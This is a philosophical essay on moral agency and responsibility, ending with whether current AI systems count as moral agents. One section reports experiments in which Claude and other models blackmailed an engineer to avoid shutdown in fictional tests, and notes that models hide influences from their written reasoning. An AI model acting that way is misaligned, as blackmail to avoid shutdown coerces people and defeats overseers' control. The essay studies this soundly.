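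A responsible moral agent can also be accountable for what it does, which requires two further capacities: responsiveness to moral reasons and moral understanding. Every responsible moral agent is therefore a deontic moral agent, but some deontic moral agents are not responsible.

Semler's examples include Suzie, a child who punches a classmate. Suppose she is eight. She knows that punching people is wrong, so what she did was wrong, but she doesn't yet understand morality well enough for us to blame her as we would an adult.

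Another example, which Semler takes from McKenna, is Lennie in John Steinbeck's *Of Mice and Men*, a strong man with a cognitive impairment who kills several animals and finally a woman. Semler thinks Lennie is not responsible for this but knows to some extent that he has done wrong. The example is awkward because Lennie doesn't mean to kill any of them, and we sometimes excuse competent adults who kill by accident. He also worries a lot that his friend George will be angry and won't let him look after the rabbits. If that were all "wrong" meant to him, he would be like the toddler who shares his toys to get more playtime.

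Semler also uses psychopaths as an example. The evidence about real psychopaths is mixed, as she acknowledges, so she asks us to suppose that they know which actions are wrong but can't appreciate moral reasons as other adults do. If such a man beats up a stranger, it would be strange either to say that he did nothing wrong or to hold him fully responsible.

This example causes trouble for her account. She says that an agent with moral concepts can act for moral reasons, but also that the psychopath, who has some moral concepts, fails to see moral considerations as reasons. If he can't act for moral reasons, it is unclear why he has obligations and the lion doesn't, since the thought that an act is wrong could never stop either of them. In her article, Semler herself explains a nonconscious agent's obligations partly by its ability to respond to moral reasons. Suzie doesn't raise this problem,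 since she can sometimes stop herself from hitting someone because it would hurt. But that means she already responds to moral reasons to some extent, which makes it harder to say how she differs in kind from an adult.

### Whether the difference is only one of degree

One could say that Suzie is a partly responsible moral agent rather than a separate kind of moral agent. We do hold twelve-year-olds more responsible than six-year-olds. Porter (2021) takes a similar view of machines in *Moral responsibility for unforeseen harms caused by autonomous systems*, arguing that a future system that learned to behave with genuine altruism would have "minimal, marginal" moral responsibility. Semler might say instead that such a system could do wrong without being responsible at all.

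Semler answers that responsibility comes in degrees, but being open to judgments of right and wrong does not. An action may be partly right, because it is right in some ways and wrong in others, but she thinks it makes no sense to say that someone is to some degree the sort of being whose actions can be right or wrong. She accepts that the underlying capacities come in degrees and that some cases will be borderline. A sharp threshold is compatible with this. Many countries, for example, give people the right to vote at eighteen, although people mature gradually. But someone has to decide where the threshold lies, and Semler doesn't say how much of a moral concept is enough.

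Semler also argues from cases in which a responsible adult does wrong without being to blame. In one, someone coerces Kanav into stealing a coworker's dog. We may not hold him responsible, but Semler thinks he still wronged his coworker. She infers that if an action can be wrong when the person isn't responsible for it, there could be agents capable only of actions like this.

That inference is doubtful. A footballer can commit a foul without being at fault, for instance by slipping and bringing an opponent down. But a dog that runs onto the pitch can't commit a foul, because only players have to follow the rules. Similarly, the theft may be wrong only because moral reasons can normally guide Kanav. Semler objects that it would be implausible to make a less sophisticated capacity depend on a more sophisticated one that the agent isn't using. But the footballer isn't using his ability to follow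 the rules when he slips, and bringing his opponent down is still a foul only because he has that ability.

The children and the psychopath are better evidence than Kanav, but they support different conclusions. If Suzie's parents are like most, they judge that the punch was wrong, but they also blame her a little and expect her to be sorry. This fits the view that she is partly responsible. The imagined psychopath fits Semler's view better, since he isn't even slightly responsible if he is wholly unresponsive to moral reasons, but his obligations are also the hardest to explain.

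### Whether it is moral agency at all

A critic might instead say that deontic moral agents are not moral agents of any kind, because we use words like "wrong" of things that plainly aren't moral agents. We say a malfunctioning computer is doing the wrong thing, for example. Semler replies that we only mean it isn't doing what it is for. We also say that a world of a million unhappy people is worse than a world of a million happy ones, but there we are judging the worlds, and only someone who brought about the worse one could have acted wrongly.

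The critic could add that when adults tell Suzie it was wrong to punch her classmate, they are only trying to teach her. Semler points out that we say the same thing when Suzie can't hear us, and that we are saying it about her even though she is imaginary. We also say it about the psychopath, whom teaching would not improve. This is a good reply. The critic would have to hold that we are mistaken whenever we say that a child who tormented a cat did something wrong.

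Someone could accept all this and still reserve the term "moral agent" for responsible agents. That disagreement would be about the label, but the label can mislead, as it does when Floridi and Sanders call a mail filter accountable but not responsible. Semler says that their separation of moral action from responsibility fits her own distinction, although her lower kind of agent, unlike theirs, must act intentionally and have moral concepts. The filter meets neither condition. Unlike Suzie, whose classmate can ask her for an apology, the filter has not acted wrongly when it deletes a letter from a hospital, even though the result is bad.

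This difference affects how we should think about responsibility gaps. A responsibility gap arises when an agent does something a normal human would be responsible for, but nobody is fully responsible for it. Suppose a bank manager puts a giraffe in charge of security and it wanders off with the money. Semler says the giraffe hasn't stolen anything, since it has no concept of stealing, so the only wrong is the manager's decision. Now suppose an official puts a child in charge of distributing welfare benefits, and the child gives them all to her friends' families. The official is to blame for appointing her, but the child's unfair choice was also wrong, and nobody is fully to blame for that.

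On Semler's account, the mail filter is like the giraffe. It may cause harm that nobody is to blame for, as lightning can, but it doesn't commit a wrong that someone ought to answer for.

### Rowlands on elephants

Other philosophers have looked for a middle position for animals. Rowlands (2012), in *¿Pueden los animales ser morales?*, describes Eleanor, a dying elephant who could no longer stand. Grace, a younger elephant from another family, helped her to her feet and tried to get her to walk. When Eleanor fell again, Grace cried out, tried to lift her, and stayed with her for an hour. Rowlands thinks Grace could be a "moral subject", meaning that moral considerations sometimes motivate her. In an interview, IAI's *Animal Morality*, he adds that moral subjects are not responsible for what they do.

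Rowlands distinguishes motivating an action from evaluating it. Suppose his wife had secretly hypnotised him so that he felt an irresistible desire to mop the floor whenever she said "Rosebud". The desire would motivate him, but nobody should praise him for mopping. Rowlands thinks a moral motive might likewise move an agent who deserves neither praise nor blame.

Grace presumably can't think that suffering is bad, so Rowlands has to explain how her motive could be a moral one. He starts with Smith, who is indignant because he thinks Jones snubbed him. Smith's indignation is mistaken if she didn't snub him, and misplaced if she did but was entitled to because he had been insufferable when they last met. So his indignation is misplaced unless Jones acted wrongly. Rowlands calls an emotion morally laden if it is misplaced unless some moral claim is true. Grace's distress would be misplaced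 unless Eleanor's suffering is bad, and this could be so even if Grace can't think that it is bad.

Kantians such as Christine Korsgaard would reply that Grace can't be acting morally, because she can't ask herself whether she ought to act on her feelings. If she can't examine a motive, she can't resist it, and it makes no sense to say that she should. Delon (2024), in *Letting Animals Off the Hook*, explains that Rowlands thinks this appeal to control leads to a regress. If Grace has no control over her feelings, a person might have no control over her thoughts about her own feelings either, and she would need further thoughts to control those. Schrynemakers (2022), in *Animal Morality*, proposes as a compromise that animals can select unconsciously between motives, which gives them enough control to act morally, but that they aren't fully responsible because they aren't aware of their reasons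 as reasons.

Rowlands's middle position is easier to reach than Semler's in one respect, because it doesn't require moral concepts. Semler allows that some animals might have moral concepts, but if Grace had none, she would be a moral subject and not a deontic moral agent, and she would have done nothing wrong by walking away from Eleanor. Semler's position is easier to reach in another respect, because a deontic moral agent could have moral concepts and no feelings, whereas Rowlands's moral subjects are moved by emotions, which animals presumably feel. A philosophical zombie would therefore fit into Semler's scheme more easily than into Rowlands's.

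Delon doubts that Rowlands's middle position is stable. According to theories like Arpaly's, Huck Finn deserves praise because he acts out of concern for what makes helping Jim right, even though he doesn't believe it is right. If Grace acts out of concern for what makes helping Eleanor right, she seems to deserve praise too. So either some animals are responsible for what they do, or they "act for moral reasons" only in a weaker sense than people do. Arpaly would choose the second option, because she thinks a dog's mind can't grasp things like friendship or respect for persons.

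Asia Ferrin argues that animals may be responsible to members of their own species but not to us. Dorna Behdadi thinks that dogs at play are accountable to each other, because they have something like our practice of asking for explanations and admitting faults. Delon worries about how people would treat animals if they believed such claims. He cites research by Jared Piazza and colleagues which found that people give animals less moral standing if they see them as harmful, and suggests that farmers who already dislike wolves might treat them worse if they also thought them immoral.

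Rowlands argues that people can have bad motives without being responsible, and uses the example of the two ten-year-old boys who murdered James Bulger in England in 1993. He thinks their motives were plainly evil, although the boys were too young to be responsible. Delon replies that a court convicted them. If we think their motives were evil, we may also think they were partly responsible, so the case weakens Rowlands's argument as much as it supports it.

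Semler can avoid Delon's dilemma because she holds that responsibility requires moral understanding as well as responsiveness to moral reasons. But this leads her to the uncomfortable verdict that Huck doesn't deserve praise. She agrees with Arpaly that he responds to the right reasons, but thinks a teenager's moral understanding isn't sufficiently developed. Many adults in Huck's town also believed that helping a slave escape was wrong, and if that belief showed that Huck wasn't responsible, it would excuse them too. Semler can reply that the adults had the capacity to understand and didn't use it. In that case Huck's excuse is his age rather than his belief, and a boy who can see that Jim is a friend and a person seems old enough for some praise.

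### Two readings of "a genuine source"

In her thesis, Semler says that deontic moral agents are genuine sources of moral action because their actions can be right or wrong. In her article, she uses almost the same phrase to define moral agents in general, but there she takes it to mean, roughly, an entity that can both act for moral reasons and be morally responsible. Suzie is a genuine source in the first sense but not the second. So Semler says in the article that young children are not moral agents, while in the thesis she counts all but the youngest as moral agents of the lower kind.

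Much of the dispute about nonconscious agents depends on which reading we choose, because some of the objections to them concern only responsibility.

| Objection | If a moral agent need only be able to act rightly or wrongly | If it must also be able to be responsible |
|---|---|---|
| Without experience, no state is about anything | Rules out nonconscious moral agents, because they would have no beliefs to act on | Rules them out |
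| Only moral emotions give a full grasp of "wrong" (Rodogno) | Rules them out, if a moral agent needs that full grasp | Rules them out, on the same condition |
| Only an agent with feelings can respond to moral reasons (Véliz) | Rules them out only if having obligations also requires this response | Rules them out |
| An agent that can't suffer can't deserve blame or punishment (Sparrow, Bernáth, Carlsson) | Does not apply | Rules them out |

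On the first reading, Bernáth and Carlsson could agree that a robot nurse which broke its promise to a patient was a moral agent and did wrong. They would deny only that anyone could blame it. On the second reading, they have to deny that it is a moral agent, and Semler has to show that it could be responsible. She argues for this stronger claim in her article, but her case is better for intentional action and moral concepts than for blame. Someone who had the thesis's reading in mind might therefore think she had proved more than she has.

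The weaker reading also meets only part of the test for dilution. A deontic moral agent has obligations and can do wrong, but it does not follow that it can deserve blame. The word "deontic" makes this clear, so Semler doesn't dilute the concept as long as she keeps the word. If a hospital dropped it and told a patient's family that a "moral agent" had been in charge, the hospital would invite them to conclude that the agent could also deserve blame.

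### Responsible agents that are unfit for some roles

In *Moral Agents Unlike Us*, Semler (2025) thinks that we sometimes have good reason to want a conscious agent to make a decision, even if a nonconscious one would decide just as well. She rejects the view she calls Indifference, which holds that we should treat a nonconscious agent like any other moral agent if it met all of her conditions, including those for responsibility.

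In her thesis, Semler describes a customer who asks a mechanic to move her up the queue because she has to get home to a sick cat. The mechanic has to weigh this against the claims of other customers, and Semler thinks it makes no difference whether the mechanic can feel anything. But when a military commander decides whether to send a soldier on a dangerous mission, we expect the commander to feel the weight of that decision and to have to live with it.

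Semler traces such cases to two differences between conscious and nonconscious agents. She assumes that only conscious beings can be wronged, so a nonconscious agent would have duties to us, but we would have none to it. It would even have to sacrifice itself to save someone from a minor violation of their rights. It would also feel no emotions, so it couldn't be a friend, however reliably it kept our secrets. She allows that people sincerely love the chatbots they talk to, but compares this to a fan's love for a celebrity.

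These differences matter more in some jobs than in others. A nonconscious doctor might be fine for a single screening, but a patient with a long illness might want a doctor who feels how serious it is. Semler would never allow nonconscious agents on juries, because jurors are supposed to be the defendant's peers, and she thinks a juror should be someone who could have been in the defendant's place.

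The appeal to feeling is the weaker part of her argument about juries. Some people feel very little for strangers, and we let them serve. If one of them weighed the evidence carefully, few of us would want a retrial. Her point about changing places is better, because even unfeeling human jurors live under the law they apply and could go to prison for breaking it.

Critics may feel that Semler has conceded what they wanted. She says that a nonconscious agent would be responsible for its actions but that we couldn't hold it responsible in all the usual ways. For example, she thinks it wouldn't make sense for a human to adopt reactive attitudes towards an artificial defendant. She also says that, since we couldn't wrong such an agent, we could punish it in whatever way had the best results, even for something it hadn't done.

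This is hard to reconcile with the claim that the agent is accountable, which is the kind of responsibility Semler's thesis requires of responsible moral agents. If resentment towards it never makes sense, then for P. F. Strawson and Shoemaker it isn't accountable. And if its guilt or innocence makes no difference to what we may do to it, "punishing" it is more like repairing a machine than sentencing a criminal. An accusation against an innocent robot would still be false, and it would still be true that the robot nurse should have kept its promise. That could be enough for Smith, who requires only answerability. For the others, Semler has described an agent between her two kinds, one that understands and responds to moral reasons but is not accountable.

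She could take back part of the concession by treating blame as a form of protest, which doesn't require the agent to feel guilty. The permission to punish the agent when it is innocent depends on her assumption that only conscious beings can be wronged. Some philosophers reject that assumption, and if they are right, we might owe the agent a fair hearing.

None of this supports Véliz or Rodogno, who think an agent without feelings would fail a much more basic requirement for moral agency. On Semler's account, a nonconscious commander would still understand why the soldier's life counted against the mission, and it would act wrongly if it sent her to her death for no good reason.

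## Whether present AI systems meet the conditions

The robot nurse that broke its promise and the commander who feels nothing are imaginary. Semler thinks such agents are possible, but argues in the same thesis, finished in January 2025, that no AI system of the time was one. She considers large language models, which learn from vast amounts of text to predict the next word and which power chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT. She also considers reinforcement learning systems, which learn by trial and error what earns the most reward. In her view, neither kind had mental states, so neither could act intentionally. Even setting that aside, she thinks AI systems had only minimal moral competence.

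### Whether the systems had beliefs and desires

On one theory, which Semler takes from Daniel Dennett, an entity has beliefs and desires if attributing them to it is a useful way to explain its behavior. We explain why a woman walks to the vegetable aisle by saying that she wants avocados, but we explain what an alarm clock does by what its makers designed it to do. Semler argues that chatbots were more like the clock. A person playing twenty questions thinks of an object and answers accordingly, but a chatbot only kept its answers consistent with one another, and it named a different object each time the user asked it to produce its last answer again. Rewording a question without changing its meaning could also change a chatbot's answer completely. An actress says contradictory things in different films too, but we can learn from interviews that she has settled beliefs of her own, and Semler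 found nothing similar behind the chatbot's roles.

She makes a related point about AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself. If a rule of chess changed, a human player would learn the new one, but AlphaZero would keep breaking it however often it lost, because its training was over.

On another theory, mental states are internal representations of things in the world. Semler doubted that language models represented the world rather than patterns in text. She cited experiments in which models that had learned "A is B" could not infer "B is A". In others, models multiplied short numbers almost perfectly but failed completely with longer ones, which suggested that they had learned shortcuts instead of multiplication. She also mentioned that models struggled to use tools such as calculators, and that o1, an OpenAI model that reasons at length before answering, still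 did badly on long planning problems.

Much of this evidence is now out of date. Language models have since solved very hard mathematical problems, and they carry out long tasks using other software, so failures at multiplication and tool use no longer count against the best systems. These advances also affect the argument from Dennett's theory. Suppose a system spends a day repairing a company's website. Describing it as predicting likely words gives us almost no idea what it will do next, but if we assume it wants to find out why customers can't log in, we can work out which files it will probably open. If usefulness is the test, the case for attributing goals to such a system is much better than it was for the chatbot playing twenty questions.

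The point about AlphaZero depends less on the date, but it is doubtful that an agent must be able to learn permanently. A man whose amnesia prevents him from forming new memories still puts the kettle on because he wants tea. Semler's doubt about whether a model's states are about the world also still applies, since on some theories a model might reason very well and have no thoughts about anything outside its text. People who hold that all such aboutness comes from conscious experience will say the same of any nonconscious system, however capable.

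### Whether they pursue goals of their own

Formosa, Hipólito and Montefiore (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and the Relationship between Agency, Autonomy, and Moral Patiency*, also deny that current AI systems are agents, but rely less on the systems' mistakes. They distinguish basic, autonomous and moral agency. A bacterium has basic agency because it adjusts its behavior to its surroundings in order to stay alive. An autonomous agent must also be able to set its own goals, choose from a decent range of options, and reflect on its values and change them. They use "moral agent" in roughly the same sense as Semler.

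Formosa and colleagues think present AI systems lack even basic agency, because the systems only pursue objectives that people gave them and can't learn from experience as they go. They consider the systems even further from autonomy and compare them to people who grew up under severe oppression, because training imposes values that the systems can't critically revise.

The comparison with the bacterium is questionable, because the bacterium didn't choose its goal of survival any more than a chess program chose the goal of winning. Formosa and colleagues would answer that the bacterium has a body to maintain, so things can go well or badly for it. That difference is real, but it is unclear why it should matter to moral agency in particular. The woman on the harbour wall acts for the drowning girl's sake, and would do so even if she had nothing at stake herself.

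Formosa and colleagues do not rule out a nonconscious moral agent in the future. They imagine a toaster that turns on a warning light because it has worked out that it ought to warn people of danger, and not just because its makers wired it to. The toaster can do too little to count as a moral agent. But a system that could identify the moral considerations in a wide range of new situations, weigh them and act on the result might have a limited form of moral agency. They suggest that engineers could build one by combining explicit moral principles with learning from examples. They think this possibility is worth exploring, but admit that what looks like moral deliberation in such a system might only be sophisticated pattern matching.

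### Moral reasons and human ratings

Semler raises that doubt about chatbots in detail. Companies use people's ratings to train them to give answers that people rate highly. She compares such a chatbot to a man who refrains from telling a sexist joke only because the women in the room would stop talking to him. The chatbot refuses to write sexist text, but would have written it if the raters had preferred it. So its reasons, if it has any, concern human preferences and not morality.

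The comparison is not quite fair to the chatbot. The man would tell his joke tonight if the women left, whereas the chatbot would write sexist text only if it had been trained differently. Many decent people would also be sexists if their parents and teachers had praised them for it. Imagining a different upbringing helps us see where an agent's values came from, but to find out what the agent responds to now, we have to keep it the same and change the situation, as we did with the rescuers at the harbour.

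Semler also replies that children grow up to question what they have learned, while chatbots showed no sign of being able to. She cites an experiment in which language models abandoned correct answers to difficult questions when a user objected with a bad argument. A system that gives up a moral judgment so easily hardly understands the reasons for it.

### Changing the wording and the context

Some recent studies change the situation and keep the system the same. In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, Van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026) collected 2,939 posts from an online forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. They had each post rewritten in eleven ways, and asked GPT-4.1 and three other models of about the same age who was at fault. Changing a trivial detail such as the weather, or adding or removing a sentence, altered 7.5 per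 cent of the verdicts, about the same share as changed when the models judged the same post again. Retelling the story from a different point of view altered 24.3 per cent.

The effect of retelling may be reasonable, because people who describe their own quarrels leave things out, and it can make sense to judge a narrator differently from a character in someone else's account. But van Nuenen and Sachdeva also found that moving the same instructions from the user's message to the separate message that sets up the model changed 22.5 per cent of verdicts on the original posts. When they gave the models a post without any instructions, the share of answers that blamed the narrator alone fell from 38.2 to 9.2 per cent. The position of the instructions has no bearing on who behaved badly, so in these cases the models weren't responding only to moral reasons.

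The models were least stable in unclear cases. Verdicts that nobody was at fault changed 54 per cent of the time, and verdicts that everyone was at fault about 51 per cent, compared with about 9 per cent for verdicts against the other party. People also waver when a case is unclear, and the study did not compare the models with people.

Kilov, Guyot and colleagues (2026), in *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs*, got a more favourable result with eight newer models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. They gave the models 1,000 short cases and asked them to list every morally relevant feature. They then tried to distract the models with an unrelated emotional story before the case, irrelevant details within it, or a chat about something else. A program scored how similar the lists were in meaning, with 1 as a perfect match. Lists for the same case with and without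 distractions had average scores of 0.80 to 0.86, while lists for unrelated cases scored between 0.57 and 0.69. A very small model, included as a check, did much worse, and some of its scores were no better than those for unrelated cases.

This shows that the distractions didn't make the eight models lose track of the case. But the test is weak, because the lists only had to be more alike than two lists about different cases. The scores are also averages, so a model could leave out the feature that mattered most and still score well if the rest of its list stayed the same. Kilov and colleagues add that a model that always gave the same vague list would look perfectly stable, so stability is necessary for moral sensitivity but not sufficient.

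Judgments must also change when something morally important changes. *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) found that nearly all of the 22 models it tested shifted their judgments depending on how a case presented the consequences, how emotionally striking it was, and how close the people in it were to one another. The study chose these factors because they influence human judgment, but a factor can do that without being a good reason. For example, it matters morally whether an injured man will lose his leg, but it is much less clear that he deserves more help because someone has described his injury vividly.

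### Training a model on reasons

Experiments at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, bear more directly on action. In earlier tests using fictional scenarios, Claude and other models had sometimes done things like blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, tried to train this behaviour out of an older model, Claude Sonnet 4, which misbehaved in 22 per cent of such tests. Training it on about 10,000 examples of an AI system behaving well in similar scenarios lowered the rate only to 15 per cent. When the AI system in the examples also explained its behaviour in terms of its values, the rate fell to about 3 per cent, and to about 1 per cent with roughly three times as much text.

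The researchers matched the larger set's result with one twenty-eighth as much text by training the model on a different kind of material, conversations in which it gave people thoughtful advice about their own ethical dilemmas. The quality of the advice mattered a great deal. Without a final step in which Claude revised each answer to fit Anthropic's statement of its principles, the rate was 19 per cent.

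A model that had only learned which actions to avoid in one kind of scenario would be like the harbour attendant with his rule book. But one model learned from giving advice about copyright disputes and then didn't blackmail anyone, so it had learned something more general. We would expect this if the model had begun to respond to the reasons against blackmail, but also if it had learned to imitate a more thoroughly described character. One finding favours the second explanation, because Claude misbehaved more often when the AI system in the story had a different name, even though the name doesn't change the reasons against sabotaging someone's research.

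Kutasov and colleagues also found that training a model on scenarios like those in the test improved its score but not its behavior in separate checks. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that training meant to make models behave well "often generalizes poorly", and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts. If a person stopped being honest whenever she changed offices, we would doubt that she had ever cared about honesty.

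### What behaviour can show about reasons

We learn what motivates other people largely by watching what they do when circumstances change, and we can learn about AI systems the same way. If a system kept its promises when nobody could check, warned people of dangers without being asked, and objected to a harmful rule its makers had taught it, that would be good evidence that it was responding to moral reasons. Behaviour can also be evidence against this, as when a system's moral verdict depends on where the instructions appear in the prompt.

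But a system could pass any set of tests by following some narrower pattern that happens to fit them all. A grocer who is honest for the sake of his reputation looks just like an honest man until he can cheat without anyone finding out. Engineers may also have trained an AI system on the tests, or on something very similar.

Asking a system for its reasons is of limited help, because its explanation can omit what influenced its answer. Semler cites experiments in which an irrelevant feature of a question swayed a model's answer but never appeared in the model's step-by-step explanation. People do this too, like the participants who preferred a male police chief and then decided that whatever quality he had mattered most. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so reading what a model writes may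 become less informative. Researchers at Anthropic therefore also examine what happens inside the model.

Suppose researchers found a state inside a robot nurse that carried the information that a patient was in pain, and the robot stopped helping her when they removed that state. They would then know that her pain influenced what the robot did. To find out whether it helped because pain is bad for her or because people rate helpful robots highly, they would also need cases in which nobody would approve of its helping. None of this would show whether the robot felt anything. On Semler's account, it wouldn't need to feel anything to be a moral agent, but someone who thinks that reasons must be felt would not accept any amount of such evidence.

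Her verdict of minimal competence now looks too harsh for the best systems, which can identify the moral features of many unfamiliar cases. But they have not shown that these features guide their behavior reliably enough for us to say that the systems act for moral reasons. A system could also list moral considerations without caring about any of them, as a person can.

### Excusing the people who build and use AI systems

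Much of the concern about diluting moral agency is practical. If people call a machine responsible, they may stop looking for the person who should have prevented the harm. According to Catholic World News, Pope Leo XIV told a group of AI scientists on 30 October 2026 that giving AI systems rights or legal personhood risks obscuring human responsibility. Legal personhood is not the same as moral agency, but a hospital could use either label to justify telling a patient's family that the system made the decision.

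Some philosophers think there may sometimes be nobody to blame for what a machine does, a problem Andreas Matthias called a responsibility gap in 2004. We usually hold people responsible only for what they could control and foresee. As machines become more complex and learn for themselves, their makers and users can control and foresee less of what the machines do, so it becomes less reasonable to hold those people responsible. Sparrow's 2007 argument about autonomous weapons starts from the same problem and adds that we can't blame the weapon either.

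On the stricter definition that Semler takes from List, only an agent can create such a gap. If she is right that existing systems are not agents, a program that mistakenly refuses someone a loan is like her giraffe in the bank, which causes harm but does no wrong. The person refused the loan may not care much about this distinction, because either way there may be nobody who will answer to him.

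The usual reply is that several people can be responsible at once, each for a different contribution, as with the Therac-25. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds the more recent example of the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes in 2018 and 2019. Investigators pointed to design errors, human errors, poor training and organisational culture.

In 1988 the crew of the American warship Vincennes mistook an Iranian airliner for a military aircraft and shot it down, killing all 290 people on board. The ship had an advanced system for tracking targets. The crews of two other warships nearby had correctly identified the airliner but did not dispute the mistake, because their captains thought the system gave the Vincennes information they lacked. Everyone involved was still responsible, but the system's reputation made people less inclined to act on that responsibility.

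Being unable to predict what a machine would do also doesn't always excuse people. The encyclopedia describes a programmer who released one of the first computer worms, a program that copies itself, and was surprised by how fast it spread. At the time, people could reasonably argue about whether he had been negligent. Today a programmer couldn't use surprise as an excuse, because everyone knows that worms get out of control. Similarly, a company that knows its system may behave unpredictably can be responsible for putting it in charge of something important, even if the company couldn't have foreseen the particular mistake.

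More than one agent can be fully responsible for the same harm. A hired killer's guilt doesn't reduce the guilt of the person who paid him. If a robot ever became a responsible moral agent, its makers could still be fully to blame for sending it out badly prepared. The danger is that people will treat responsibility as a fixed amount to be divided, and companies have an interest in encouraging this.

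But sharing responsibility widely can be unfair. Semler mentions Madeleine Elish's "moral crumple zones", in which people take the blame for machine decisions they had little control over. A nurse who has thirty seconds to approve each of a program's recommendations may be the last human in the process without being the one most at fault. So the reply works only if we ask what each person could have done.

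The risk that people will misuse a label isn't evidence about whether the label is accurate. If a robot nurse did understand and respond to moral reasons, denying this just to keep its manufacturer accountable would be dishonest. Denying that machines are agents also doesn't guarantee that people will accept responsibility, since a company can still blame "a technical fault".

Semler gives the example of Camilla, an executive who has to dismiss one of two employees and has no time to decide which. She could leave the decision to a coin toss, her assistant manager or an AI system. The assistant manager can consider what each employee deserves, and he and Camilla can both answer for the result. Semler argues that when the stakes are high, it is wrong to leave such a decision to a system that isn't a moral agent, even if the system is accurate, because mere behaviour then replaces what should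 have been a moral action. If Camilla's company wrongly called the system a moral agent, the dismissed employee might believe that someone had weighed his case.
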